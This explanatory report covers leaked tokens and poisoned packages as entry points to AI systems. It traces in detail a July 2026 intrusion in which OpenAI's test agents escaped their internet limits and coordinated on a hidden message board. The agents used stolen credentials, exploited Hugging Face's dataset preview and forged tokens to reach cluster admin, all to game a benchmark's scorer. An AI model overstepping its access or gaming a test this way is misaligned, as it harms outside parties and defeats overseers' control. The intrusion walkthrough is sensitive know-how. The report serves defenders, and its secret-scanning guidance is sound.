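# Leaked credentials and software supply-chain exposure as entry points to AI agents and model-hosting platforms

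## How credentials, packages and models give access to AI systems

Developers assemble most AI systems from parts that other people made. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by running commands, browsing or calling tools. Developers building one usually download a model from a model-hosting platform, a site that stores and serves the models, datasets and small applications its users upload. Hugging Face runs the best-known one. They also install software libraries by name from a package registry, a public store such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. The finished agent needs credentials to read the company's files, query a database or pay for calls to a commercial model. Credentials are passwords, tokens or keys that let whoever holds them act as a given user or program.

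Intruders can get into AI systems through leaked credentials and through the parts those systems download. People publish credentials by accident, typically inside code they share, and a stranger who finds one can use it. The downloaded parts, together with outside data and build tools, form the system's supply chain. Anyone who can alter one part of it can get code or data into every system that fetches that part. Intruders often combine the two routes. OpenAI later reported that in July 2026 its AI agents used Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, along with malicious datasets, to break into Hugging Face's production machines.

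### What a token proves

A token is a string of characters used as a credential, often by a program. A program cannot read a one-time code off a phone, so it sends its token with each request. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines the usual kind, the bearer token, as one that any holder can use "in any way that any other party in possession of it can". The service checks that the token is valid, but nothing in the request shows whether it came from the owner or from someone who copied it. Stronger designs also require the sender to prove possession of a cryptographic key, and bearer tokens are easy to use and to steal because they lack this requirement.

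On Hugging Face, for example, a read token lets its holder download everything the owner can read, including the private repositories of the owner's organisations, according to the company's *User access tokens*. A write token also lets the holder change whatever the owner can change. A fine-grained token covers only the resources that the owner picks, such as a single model. A token's scope is the set of actions and resources it permits. Since July 2026, users can also pick a ready-made scope such as read-only, inference (running a model) or full access, according to Hugging Face's *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026).

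A credential's scope limits the damage if it is stolen, though sometimes by less than it appears to. Security engineers use the term blast radius for everything an intruder can reach with one stolen credential, including any other credentials found along the way. A read token that opens a private repository also exposes any passwords left in it. npm, which is owned by the code-sharing company GitHub, lets developers create tokens that skip the second login check so that automated jobs can publish. According to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026), an attacker with a leaked one could take over the account, create new tokens and add a maintainer. Since July 2026, GitHub has required a person to pass the second check for those actions.

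A stolen token is useful only until it expires. The sample token in Jones and Hardt's standard lasts 3,600 seconds, but many tokens in daily use last until someone cancels them. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), a thief can keep one of PyPI's long-lived tokens and use it much later, even if nobody noticed the original break-in. Both PyPI and Hugging Face now let automated jobs request a fresh, short-lived token at each run. This helps a lot when tokens turn up in old files, but less when an intruder is already running code inside the job. Trent (2026), in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, lists short-lived publishing credentials among the usual starting points of an attack.

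Some services look up each token in their own records. Others write the user's name, the scope and the expiry date into the token itself, then sign it digitally with a signing key so that an attacker can't edit it, for example to extend its life. The signing key is more valuable to an attacker than a single token, because anyone who steals it can make new tokens that the service will accept, for any user and with any expiry date. Cancelling the forged tokens one at a time doesn't solve the problem, since the thief can always make more. The service has to replace the key, which also stops every legitimate token that depends on it from working.

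Tokens leak through ordinary habits, such as writing a token directly into code for convenience and then sharing the file. The sample program in Hugging Face's own documentation has the token written into the code this way. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports about 28.6 million new secrets (another word for credentials) in public code on GitHub during 2025. GitGuardian sells tools that search for leaked secrets, so it has an interest in reporting a large number, and some of those secrets may have stopped working.

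### When a stranger's code can run

Installing a package can mean running a program that the package's author wrote, not just copying files. The standard Python installer, pip, does this by default when a package arrives as source code and has to be built first, according to pip's *Secure installs*. The build program runs with the developer's permissions before the developer has used the package, so it can read the same files and open the same network connections as the developer.

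Ready-built packages skip that step, but their code can still run later, as the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* describes. A package's opening code runs whenever a program imports (loads) the package. The malicious code in the April 2026 releases of Lightning, a library for training models, was triggered this way. A package can also leave behind a small start-up file. According to *site*, part of Python's official documentation, code in such files runs every time Python starts, whether or not any program uses the package. A poisoned release of LiteLLM, a library through which programs call many companies' language models, worked this way in March 2026. Python's developers are retiring the old start-up format, and Python will ignore code in it from version 3.18. The replacement format, new in version 3.15, also runs package code at every start,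 so defenders should expect attackers to still be able to run code at start-up, although the Handbook describes the change as closing the gap.

npm, the JavaScript package manager, used to run packages' installation scripts automatically. Since version 12, released in July 2026, it runs them only if the developer approves them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). This change doesn't stop malicious code that runs after installation. In September, *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* (Antipov, 2026) reported on malware that had got into npm and PyPI at the same time and became active only when someone ran the code normally, not when they installed it.

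A model consists mostly of numbers, and some file formats are safer to load than others. Some model files use pickle, Python's format for saved objects, which can run code when a program opens the file. Some models also come with their own Python files, which the user has to run to load the model.

When a visitor previews the first rows of a dataset in a web browser, the platform opens the file on one of its own servers and sends back only the result. Any code the file triggers therefore runs on the platform's server instead of the visitor's computer. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the July intrusion began this way, when a malicious dataset ran code on a machine that processes uploads, and that the intruder went on from there to collect further credentials.

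### How leaked tokens and poisoned packages feed each other

Code that runs on a developer's machine can read the tokens stored there, and some of those tokens can publish packages, so leaked credentials and compromised packages can each lead to the other. An intruder with a token for a popular package releases a new version containing hidden code. Other developers install the new version, many of them automatically. The hidden code searches each machine for tokens and sends them to the intruder, who uses the ones that can publish other packages to repeat the process with several packages instead of one. A leaked write token for a model-hosting platform can serve the same purpose, with an altered model in place of the altered package, although the self-spreading cases described below all involved packages.

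Build pipelines, the automated services that test, package and publish software, are the most valuable targets in this loop. They install packages repeatedly and unattended, and they usually hold powerful credentials, often including those for publishing. GitGuardian found that 59% of the machines compromised in the second wave of Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading package, belonged to build pipelines rather than being personal computers. It also found more than ten secrets on 44% of the compromised machines, which helps explain how one infection leads to so many more.

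A series of thefts in March 2026 followed this pattern. According to Akamai, which sells security services, a criminal group known as TeamPCP reportedly started with one access token, stolen through a badly configured build pipeline at Trivy. Trivy is a free tool that scans software for security flaws, so it runs inside many other pipelines. The group used the token three weeks after the theft, and a token that expired after an hour would have been useless by then. According to PyPI, the Trivy compromise then exposed another token, and malicious versions of LiteLLM and of Telnyx, a communications library, followed.

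The malicious code in the LiteLLM release stole cloud credentials, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys that programs use to call other services, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog. The bad versions were downloaded more than 119,000 times in the two and a half hours before PyPI blocked them. The number of victims is lower than that, since a single pipeline may download the same package dozens of times a day. But anyone who uses LiteLLM is likely to keep keys to several AI companies' services on the same machine.

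GitHub says the attacks of the past year followed the same sequence, in which attackers compromised one project, stole credentials, and then spread the attack rapidly. It concludes that no single security measure can stop such attacks.

### Who comes in this way

Some intruders are ordinary criminals. They may use a stolen credential to copy data or run up someone else's computing bill, or they may sell the access. The person who finds a token may not be the one who does the damage, which can come months later.

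A self-spreading package, or worm, needs no further work from its maker once it is released. According to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, the Shai-Hulud worm compromised over 500 npm packages in September 2025. It used each developer's stolen credentials to log in to npm, add its code to other packages and publish them. It also posted the credentials in a public repository, where other intruders could take them. In August 2026, Muncaster's *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (2026) reported a worm that reached a similar number of packages, but very popular ones. The two billion figure measures the packages' popularity, not the number of infected copies. Trent thinks such worms went from novel to ordinary in 2026, which seems right given that another appeared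 that September.

AI agents are the newest kind of intruder. An attacker can direct an agent at a target, or an agent can stray there from a test. The second happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and went to Hugging Face looking for material to help them solve their test tasks. The difference matters much more for assigning blame than for defending the system during an intrusion. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it described an attacker and did not know which model was involved. OpenAI disclosed its role five days later.

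Agents make it easier, at least in principle, to try many small weaknesses, whereas a human intruder has time to pursue only a few. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding, ten attempts will produce a success about 1% of the time, and five thousand attempts more than 99% of the time. This assumes that the attempts are independent. Real ones often fail for a shared reason, so the true figure will be lower. Agents can also test more combinations of weaknesses. Twenty minor flaws make 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible triples, which is more than most people would have the patience to test but not many for a program. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), Hugging Face similarly says that agents test more paths, replace failed ones faster, and leave defenders far more evidence to read. More attempts don't overcome every obstacle, though; for example, a service that has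 cancelled a token will refuse it every time.

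## The 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, step by step

On 27 July 2026, two weeks after the intrusion by OpenAI's agents ended, Hugging Face published a technical timeline of it. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published a third account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They work for METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, and had spent six days at OpenAI going through the agents' messages and transcripts.

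The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, but most ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass. They reached the internet, which OpenAI had not intended, and searched for material about the test.

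They also shared what they found by leaving notes for one another in a service that OpenAI had set up for downloading software packages. Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. A credential that one agent found was soon available to hundreds. All times below are in UTC.

### Exposed tokens in May

OpenAI's agents had already used strangers' tokens two months earlier. On 13 May, during a training run that permitted web access, an agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't open. After several fruitless searches, it tried to find the file on Hugging Face using a publicly exposed user token. Apparently neither the token's owner nor the platform had revoked it.

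On 26 May, agents on another job found six exposed Hugging Face tokens and used them to write as well as read. In just over an hour, they saved a file to one user's repository, requested a new private dataset under the same account, and built a small relay on Spaces, the part of Hugging Face that runs users' applications. A relay passes web requests on to other sites, so anyone who can reach the relay can use it to reach those sites. The agents then built another relay under a second user's account.

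The agents could have done none of this with read-only tokens. Some owners may well have needed write access for their work, but a fine-grained token limited to one repository would have confined the agents to it.

OpenAI has no evidence that the May activity was connected with the July attack, but it was one of the warning signs that came before it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal team noticed forbidden internet access in May, and in June on-call staff looked into suspicious activity from an evaluation and let it continue.

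### A base and a storage account

On 9 July the agents gained access to a machine outside OpenAI that could reach the internet freely. It belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing provider. The customer had put an application online for running code in cybersecurity tests. In Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, says the customer's endpoint (the web address where the application receives requests) "allowed anyone on the internet to use their sandboxes for code execution".

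Accounts differ on whether the application required authentication. OpenAI's report describes the endpoint as requiring none, but its table of events lists agents sharing a key for the application that morning. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, summarises a talk that OpenAI gave in August and mentions a weak key. According to Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, an unknown third party had deployed the application under the name of CyberGym, a public cybersecurity test, and had exposed an endpoint that the original CyberGym software doesn't provide. The accounts could both be true if a key protected one endpoint but not another. In either case, a proper login check on every endpoint that runs code would have kept the agents out.

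The agents took full control of the customer's container, a walled-off environment for running one program. They didn't get into Modal's own platform, whose isolation between customers held. For the rest of the campaign, they used the container to call other services with exposed credentials, forward requests and publish results. The container also held email credentials. One agent proposed using them to ask a dataset's owner for access, but dropped the idea after another objected that this would be social engineering (tricking a person into helping). Neither Hugging Face nor the dataset's owner had control over any of this.

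That evening the agents found credentials for an account on a software package service that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". The credentials were in a public archive of posts from the text-sharing site Pastebin. Within 45 minutes the agents had uploaded their first files to the account. They used it until 13 July to store tools, stolen credentials and copies of replies from other systems, and to plant a false software image in a cache at OpenAI. Cancelling the credential before 9 July would have protected the account, but deleting the original post probably would not have, because the archive had its own copy.

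### Fourteen write tokens

The search for Hugging Face credentials had begun that same morning. An agent had come across a Hugging Face dataset containing records of another model's attempts at CyberGym. The dataset was gated, meaning its owner had to approve each reader, and the agent asked on the message board whether anyone had a login.

At 09:41 on 10 July another agent found 14 valid user tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face. It confirmed that the accounts had write access and posted the tokens on the board. Hugging Face had issued the tokens and hosted the dataset, so it could scan public datasets for its own tokens and cancel any it found without waiting for the owners. If it did run such a scan, the scan missed these 14.

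The stolen tokens mattered more for the accounts they belonged to than for what they gave access to. Agents that tried to register their own accounts were sometimes rejected as bots, but a stolen token came with an existing account. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that chose one token over others because the token's account looked established and so seemed more likely to be approved for a gated dataset. Manual approval slowed the agents down. A few owners let them in, others never answered, and some datasets had no way to request access.

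None of this gave the agents access to Hugging Face's internal systems, which the tokens' owners couldn't reach either. To get further, the agents needed Hugging Face's own machines to do something they weren't supposed to do.

### From a dataset preview to the workers' secrets

They found one in the service that previews datasets, where a worker (a program on Hugging Face's production machines) opens each file. At 04:35 on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset file that referred to data stored elsewhere, which file formats for large datasets legitimately allow. The reference pointed to files on the worker's own machine, and three minutes later the worker returned their contents as if they were ordinary rows.

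Those files included the worker's settings, with passwords and tokens for Hugging Face's production systems, and the source code of the preview service. By 05:04 some of the credentials were on the message board. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by an IT company, explains that Hugging Face checked such references only if they pointed to remote addresses. Checking local ones as well would have stopped this file. Keeping valuable credentials away from the worker would have helped against any flaw of this kind, including undiscovered ones.

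One credential in the settings was a database password that never changed. It opened an internal database belonging to the preview service, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. The agents read this database but didn't alter it. A short-lived password would have helped less against agents this quick than a rule limiting which programs could use it.

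The agents learned from the source code how the service handled incoming files, and they found a second flaw. The service treated a text field in a dataset's configuration as an instruction to carry out. At 16:07 an agent used this flaw to run its first command on a worker.

In the eleven and a half hours since the first disclosure, most of the agents on the message board had dropped their other projects and joined in. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents then active took part. Hugging Face shut down the preview service two days later. If it had done so during those hours, the agents would have kept some production credentials and a copy of the source code, but would have had no worker to run commands on.

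The agents then sent instructions through a public dataset on Hugging Face, because they couldn't contact the compromised workers directly. A program on each worker checked the dataset every five seconds for new commands and uploaded the results there. The agents also used paste sites and more than a hundred throwaway addresses at a service that records web requests. The usual remedy is to limit outbound access, and a short list of permitted destinations would have blocked these outside services. Blocking Hugging Face itself is harder, since a preview worker has to read datasets from there. But the worker presumably has no need to upload to a stranger's dataset, and a rule against that would have cut the channel.

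In the end the agents ran code on 41 workers.

### From one worker to several clusters

After the agents ran their first command on a worker, they needed few new software flaws. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) finds that nearly every later step relied on credentials that Hugging Face's systems were built to accept, or on permissions they had already granted. Moving from one compromised machine or account to others is called lateral movement, and each step here depended on what the previous credential allowed.

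The first credentials came from the cloud provider. Cloud machines can usually get temporary credentials that identify the machine from a local address called the metadata service. Hugging Face's workers could reach that address, so the agents could too. The credentials gave only limited access, and when a GPT-5.6 Sol agent tried to use one set to get wider listings and stored secrets, Hugging Face's systems denied the requests. After the attack, Hugging Face blocked its workers from the metadata service, which causes little disruption if the workers never needed it.

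Other permissions were far too broad. Hugging Face runs its programs on clusters, which are groups of machines controlled by one management system. An account within the workers' reach could start new programs anywhere in its cluster, including programs with full control of the machine they ran on. At 19:53 the agents started one of these, then placed copies on 11 servers, set up to come back if deleted. A preview worker doesn't need to start other programs, and an account without that permission would have kept the agents inside the worker.

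With that control the agents could read more of the cluster's stored secrets. Dubach reports that Hugging Face's defences denied 84 operations against the stores that held credentials and cluster keys. But the agents could still open one stored object, which contained 136 keys. Splitting that object so that each program could read only the keys it used would have made the defences much more effective.

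One of the 136 was the credential for an internal service that connects Hugging Face's clusters. The service used it for every cluster, and a configuration error had put the service's account in the group with full administrative rights. The agents became administrators of two clusters within one second. noze dates this to 22:43 on 11 July, about six and a half hours after the first command on a worker. OpenAI gives a longer figure, under 13 hours, because it also counts what the agents did early on 12 July, when they started programs with access to the underlying machines in other connected clusters.

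The connecting service listed about 54 clusters. Neither company found that the agents had taken over nearly that many, but the list gives an idea of how many the credential could have exposed. Separate credentials for each cluster, with ordinary rights, would have limited the loss to one cluster.

Hugging Face describes the weaknesses as familiar. In extracts collected by skybrian (2026) in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company lists unsafe dataset processing, exposed cloud metadata, overly broad access and long-lived credentials, and adds that a capable human attacker could have found the same flaws. This assessment seems right for the steps inside the clusters, but it slightly understates the novelty of the entry, which took two flaws in the preview service that nobody had reported.

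### Forged tokens, the private network and the source code

The agents also found a signing key among the secrets, which let them make their own tokens for Hugging Face's internal storage service. By 09:50 on 12 July they had a working token, and they used it to download a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file from a user's account. The theft didn't require a leak by the user, who could not have prevented it. Only the service can protect its users from this, by keeping the key in a separate system that signs tokens on request and never releases it. OpenAI suffered the same kind of theft a week later, when another of its models found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and made itself an administrator.

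Throughout that day the agents kept collecting credentials from workers in four cloud regions. They took database passwords, tokens for the company's messaging platform and dozens of keys for outside services. Any of these might have given them access to another system, and Hugging Face had to replace them all.

Another key from the stored secrets let anyone who had it add machines to Hugging Face's VPN, the private network that its staff and internal systems use. Hugging Face had issued the key for automated jobs. The agents used it to add machines 181 times, often under new names, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, though noze interprets 181 as the number of machines they reached over the network. On the evening of 12 July they added the Modal customer's container, which until then had no direct path into Hugging Face's clusters. The key would have been almost useless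 to them if it had worked only once, or only from Hugging Face's build machines.

Hugging Face protected its code repositories at the network level, so the agents needed the VPN to reach them. Once inside the private network, they could list the company's repositories using a key that belonged to an application Hugging Face used to manage its code. Shortly before 1 a.m. on 13 July, they downloaded four private repositories. The network restriction and the key requirement were each reasonable protections, but the compromised cluster could read the secrets needed to get past both.

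Later on 13 July the agents used the application's write access to change one private repository and propose a code change, apparently so that the build pipeline would run it and reveal more credentials. OpenAI reports that the agents triggered the pipeline to send a signal out over the network. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that execution controls blocked the attempt. The proposed change never became part of Hugging Face's code. This step still posed the greatest danger to people outside Hugging Face, because a successful change could have reached the many developers who install its software.

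### What the agents did not reach or alter

Two attempts to access the main production database failed because it accepted connections only from approved network addresses. OpenAI lists production database credentials among those the agents took on 12 July, so the agents may have had a valid password and still been blocked. The address restriction is an older and simpler control than several that failed during the intrusion.

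The agents accessed customer content in only five datasets, according to Hugging Face's timeline as quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The datasets' names and files suggest a connection with ExploitGym and CyberGym. The agents also read operational records tied to searches of the preview service. Hugging Face found no other affected customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages. It inspected every repository that the agents' tokens could reach, compared its published software with the expected versions, and found no unauthorised change that had reached customers.

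Dubach notes that such findings cover only what Hugging Face examined, and that "no unauthorised package shipped" does not rule out that the agents had permission to change the code. Likewise, Hugging Face's network records show no bulk copying of the internal database, but the agents did take four code repositories and some private files.

Luck also limited the damage. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including those that had been coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended the runs. It wasn't Hugging Face, which locked out the remaining agents only on 13 July. The number of actions Hugging Face recovered fell from 7,677 on 11 July to 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July, which fits with many agents stopping on 12 July. If those agents had kept running, there might have been more than one attempt on the build pipeline.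 The short list of affected datasets is therefore weaker evidence that Hugging Face's remaining defences were strong than it might seem.

### Where the July and August accounts differ

The companies' accounts disagree in places, mostly because the companies revised them as they learned more, worked from different records, or counted different things. Hugging Face had its own logs and some it recovered from the Modal customer's container, while OpenAI had the logs of its test environment.

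| | July accounts | August reports | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | One agent system | About 700 agents | Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' messages to one another |
| Start | 9 July, 02:28 | 8 July, 00:06 | Hugging Face starts with the first action it recovered, OpenAI with the first internet access |
| Full control of the Modal customer's container | 9 July, 04:01 | 9 July, 11:34 | Unclear; OpenAI gives the first access it could confirm |
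| Hugging Face machines | 11 servers | 41 workers | Servers on which agents placed highly privileged programs, against workers that ran any of their code |
| Accounts on other services | Four | Two described in detail | The August report concentrates on those that helped the attack |

The earlier time for the Modal customer's container looks more plausible, because OpenAI's own table shows that at 03:32 agents were sharing full instructions for breaking into it.

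Hugging Face first reported more than 17,000 actions in the attack and later about 17,600. This counts only the actions it could recover, most of which failed. Hugging Face also issued a correction to clear up confusion about the attack's length. The whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, including about two and a half inside Hugging Face.

Hugging Face also changed its description of the first flaw. On 16 July it wrote that both flaws in its dataset processing had let the attacker run code. According to the later timeline and OpenAI's report, the first flaw only disclosed files, and the second let the attacker run code. Defenders who read only the 16 July notice might look for malicious programs and miss a data file that makes a service disclose its own passwords.

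The two August reports give different counts of the tokens of 10 July. OpenAI counts 14, while Wijk and colleagues write that the agent "quickly found two working credentials". They hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, so nobody had reconciled the figures. OpenAI's total is probably more accurate, since its investigators had access to more of the records. The two credentials may be the ones the agent found first.

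Accounts of the agents' aims changed the most. In July, OpenAI (2026) described models fixed on finding solutions to ExploitGym, which they obtained "directly from Hugging Face's production database". Hugging Face's timeline doesn't support the claim about the database, if OpenAI meant the main one, because both attempts on it failed. But Hugging Face agreed that the agents had come to steal solutions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out how far METR and Redwood's findings differ from this account. They found that within hours of meeting on the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task. The agents expected the test's automated scorer to check how they had got their answers, and went to Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

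The evidence for this is good but not perfect. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the written reasoning of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour, but didn't have time to check the classifications in detail. Ninety-seven attackers showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, so most had both aims. The scorer came first for about 60 and the solutions or records for about 30. The researchers also learned that OpenAI's scorer never read the transcripts, so the attackers could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

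## Finding the credentials you have already leaked

The 14 tokens that OpenAI's agents picked up on 10 July 2026 were in a public dataset, where their owners could have found them first by secret scanning. This involves listing the places where an organisation's credentials may have ended up, running a program that picks out likely strings, and checking which of them still grant access.

### Where to look

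Most leaks turn up in code, so the search usually starts there. Code repositories record every commit (a saved set of changes), so the scanner needs to read the whole history as well as the current files. It should also read private repositories. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored in 2025, compared with 5.6% of public ones. Company repositories are probably bigger than hobby projects, which may explain part of the gap, but people also take less care with files they don't expect strangers to read.

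Staff also leak company credentials from their own accounts. In Wiz's *Leaking Secrets in the Age of AI*, 56% of the secrets that affected a company were in employees' personal repositories. Wiz sells cloud security, including a secret scanner, and didn't choose its sample systematically. Even so, a company that scans only its official account will miss many leaked credentials.

The next files to check are notebooks, which combine code, notes and the code's output, and which data scientists use for experiments. Wiz found more secrets in notebooks than in any other type of file. One developer had kept a key outside the notebook, but then printed the settings to check them, and the notebook saved the key in its output. Clearing the output before sharing a notebook prevents this. Some scanners may also skip very large notebooks, so their size limits are worth checking.

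On model-hosting platforms, the search should cover datasets and applications as well as models. A dataset made from support logs or agent transcripts will contain any password that appeared in them.

Container images, the packaged files from which containers start, are made of layers. A file added in one layer stays in the image even if a later layer deletes it. Developers also build new images on top of old ones, so they can inherit secrets they never typed. Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Space is My Zone*, traced one Hugging Face token to the image of an official application on Replicate, another model-hosting platform. The same token was in the images of 76 other applications.

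Agents' configuration files need a separate search. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard introduced in November 2024, and the settings for each tool often include a key. GitGuardian and Wiz both found popular set-up guides with instructions to put the key directly in the configuration file. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, the programs that provide tools to agents. Of these servers, 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on fixed keys or tokens.

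People also paste passwords into chat messages and support tickets, often when something has broken and a colleague needs access quickly. GitGuardian reports that 28% of the incidents it recorded in 2025 were entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira. Only 4% involved both code and these tools. It rated 56.7% of the incidents outside code as critical, compared with 43.7% of those found only in code.

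Build logs are usually searched last, though they can reveal as much as code. If a program prints its settings during a build, those settings, including any credentials, end up in the log. Many pipelines replace secrets in their logs with placeholders, but only the secrets they can recognize. When an agent runs a tool, the tool's output also usually goes back to the language model, which may repeat it in response to a later question.

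Laptops and build machines also hold copies of credentials. GitGuardian examined the data that the second Shai-Hulud worm stole and found each working secret in about eight places on the same machine.

### Why deleting the file isn't enough

When a developer deletes a file containing a password, the repository saves a new version without the file but keeps the old version, so anyone who can read the history can still read the password. Developers can rewrite the history, but this changes only their own copy. Other people may already have downloaded the repository or made a fork, a separate copy under another account.

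*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines leaked credentials in agent skills, which are small packages of instructions and code that give an agent a new ability. Developers removed most of the credentials the researchers reported, but the same credentials survived in more than 50 forks. Even deleting a fork may not remove the exposure. Wiz's *Exposure Report*, a study of leading AI companies, describes a Hugging Face token in a deleted fork that gave access to about 1,000 private models.

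Automated copying is even harder to undo. Search engines, archives and AI companies continually copy public pages, and their copies remain after the originals are gone. The Pastebin archive that led the agents to a storage account in July was one such copy. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, people could use the AI assistant Copilot to retrieve files from private repositories that had briefly been public.

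Taking a whole server offline also does not cancel the credentials it exposed. GitGuardian found that about 18% of the exposed Docker registries (stores of container images) it had discovered were no longer accessible a few weeks later, yet some of their credentials still worked. The owner of a secret that has been public, even for a few minutes, should assume that someone has it and cancel it.

### How a scanner recognises a secret

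Many services give their tokens a fixed beginning, a set length and a limited range of characters. Hugging Face's user tokens, for example, start with "hf_". A scanner has a rule for each format and reports every string that matches. This works well for formats the scanner's makers know about, but Wiz found that one or more popular scanners missed keys for Perplexity, Groq, NVIDIA and Weights & Biases, which are all well known in AI. GitGuardian found 113,000 leaked keys for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in 2025, and blames such leaks partly on the delay before protective tools cover a new provider.

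Scanners can also miss a familiar format because their rules depend on the characters around the credential. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) generated credentials to fit each scanner's rules and placed them in different surroundings. Mishra's own scanner caught at least 99.76% of them in ten kinds of surroundings but only 52% when the credential ended in a hyphen. Gitleaks, a widely used free scanner, missed most types of credential entirely when the next character wasn't on a short built-in list. TruffleHog, another free scanner, had neither problem but recognised the fewest types.

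Some of these failures are rare in practice. For example, about one in 64 tokens of one common format would trigger the hyphen problem. An organisation can still easily test its scanner by putting revoked tokens of each type it uses into files like its own and checking which ones the scanner reports.

Scanners test strings with no known format for randomness. The usual measure is Shannon entropy in bits per character, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the fraction of the string made up of character i. The word "password" scores 2.75, and a string of 32 different characters scores 5. The scanner flags long strings that score above a threshold. The test also flags the fingerprints that programs use to identify files, because they look as random as keys, and it misses most passwords that people make up themselves.

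Context removes many of these false alarms. A random string next to "api_key" is more suspicious than one in a list of file fingerprints, and "your-api-key-here" is plainly a placeholder. Chen and colleagues began with 17,022 skills, of which 8,679 contained words or patterns associated with credentials. Automatic checks of the wording and of what the code did with the values left 3,156. Running those in isolation with fake credentials left 1,427, and manual review confirmed that 520 of them exposed credentials, about 6% of the 8,679.

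The last step is a validity check, in which the scanner tests whether the issuer accepts the credential. *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (Lanyado, 2023) did this with a Hugging Face request that returns a token's owner, organisations and permissions. Those details also help to decide which leaks to deal with first, since a write token for a company's models is more urgent than a read token for a hobby project.

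Such a check is harmless if it only looks up the token's owner. Lanyado went further and created a test model in Meta's Llama organisation, though the lookup had already returned the token's permissions. An organisation should check only credentials that it owns or has permission to test, and should send each one only to its issuer, because sending it to anyone else would leak it.

### Why most alarms are false

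Secrets are rare among the strings in a company's files, so even an accurate scanner will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the files contain a million strings long enough to be credentials, 200 of which are real credentials, and the scanner catches 90% of the real ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It would report 180 credentials and 4,999 harmless strings, so only about 3.5% of its alarms would be real.

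In general, the share of alarms that are real is rh / (rh + (1 − r)f), where r is the fraction of strings that are credentials, h is the fraction of credentials that the scanner catches, and f is the fraction of harmless strings that it flags. When r is this small, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the catch rate. Catching every credential would raise the share only to 3.8%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth would raise it to about 26%. Scanning files in which secrets are ten times as common would have nearly the same effect, so notebooks and configuration files are a good place to start if time is short.

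Real scanners also raise many false alarms. *Argus* (2025) counted 370 from TruffleHog and 635 from Gitleaks in ten popular repositories. In *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023), 75% of the alarms from GitHub's scanner and 46% of those from Gitleaks were real. These shares depend heavily on which files are scanned. When Mishra moved from artificial test files to real code, the scanners' ranking by false alarms reversed.

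A validity check makes the list much shorter. In the invented example, the results might look like this:

| Result of the check | Real credentials | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer confirms that it works | 60 | 0 |
| Issuer rejects it | 40 | 1,000 |
| No issuer to ask | 80 | 3,999 |
| Total | 180 | 4,999 |

The company now has 60 urgent cases instead of 5,179 alarms. But suppose 30 of the 80 real credentials in the third row also work. If the company acts only on the confirmed ones, it will miss a third of the 90 working credentials its scanner found, plus any working ones among the 20 the scanner didn't flag.

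The third row would include passwords for internal systems, private cryptographic keys, tokens for services the company built itself, and signing keys like the one the agents took from Hugging Face. The second row can also be wrong. A database that accepts connections only from approved addresses will refuse the right password if the scanner connects from a different address. Mishra found that some scanning rules cut off a token's final character, which will also cause the issuer to reject it.

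GitGuardian reports that ranking secrets by validity alone misses 46% of the critical ones, meaning those that score at least 85 out of 100 on its own risk scale. Its data come from business customers, and it sells the kind of risk ranking it recommends instead. The exact percentage may not hold elsewhere, but scanners clearly can't validate many dangerous secrets.

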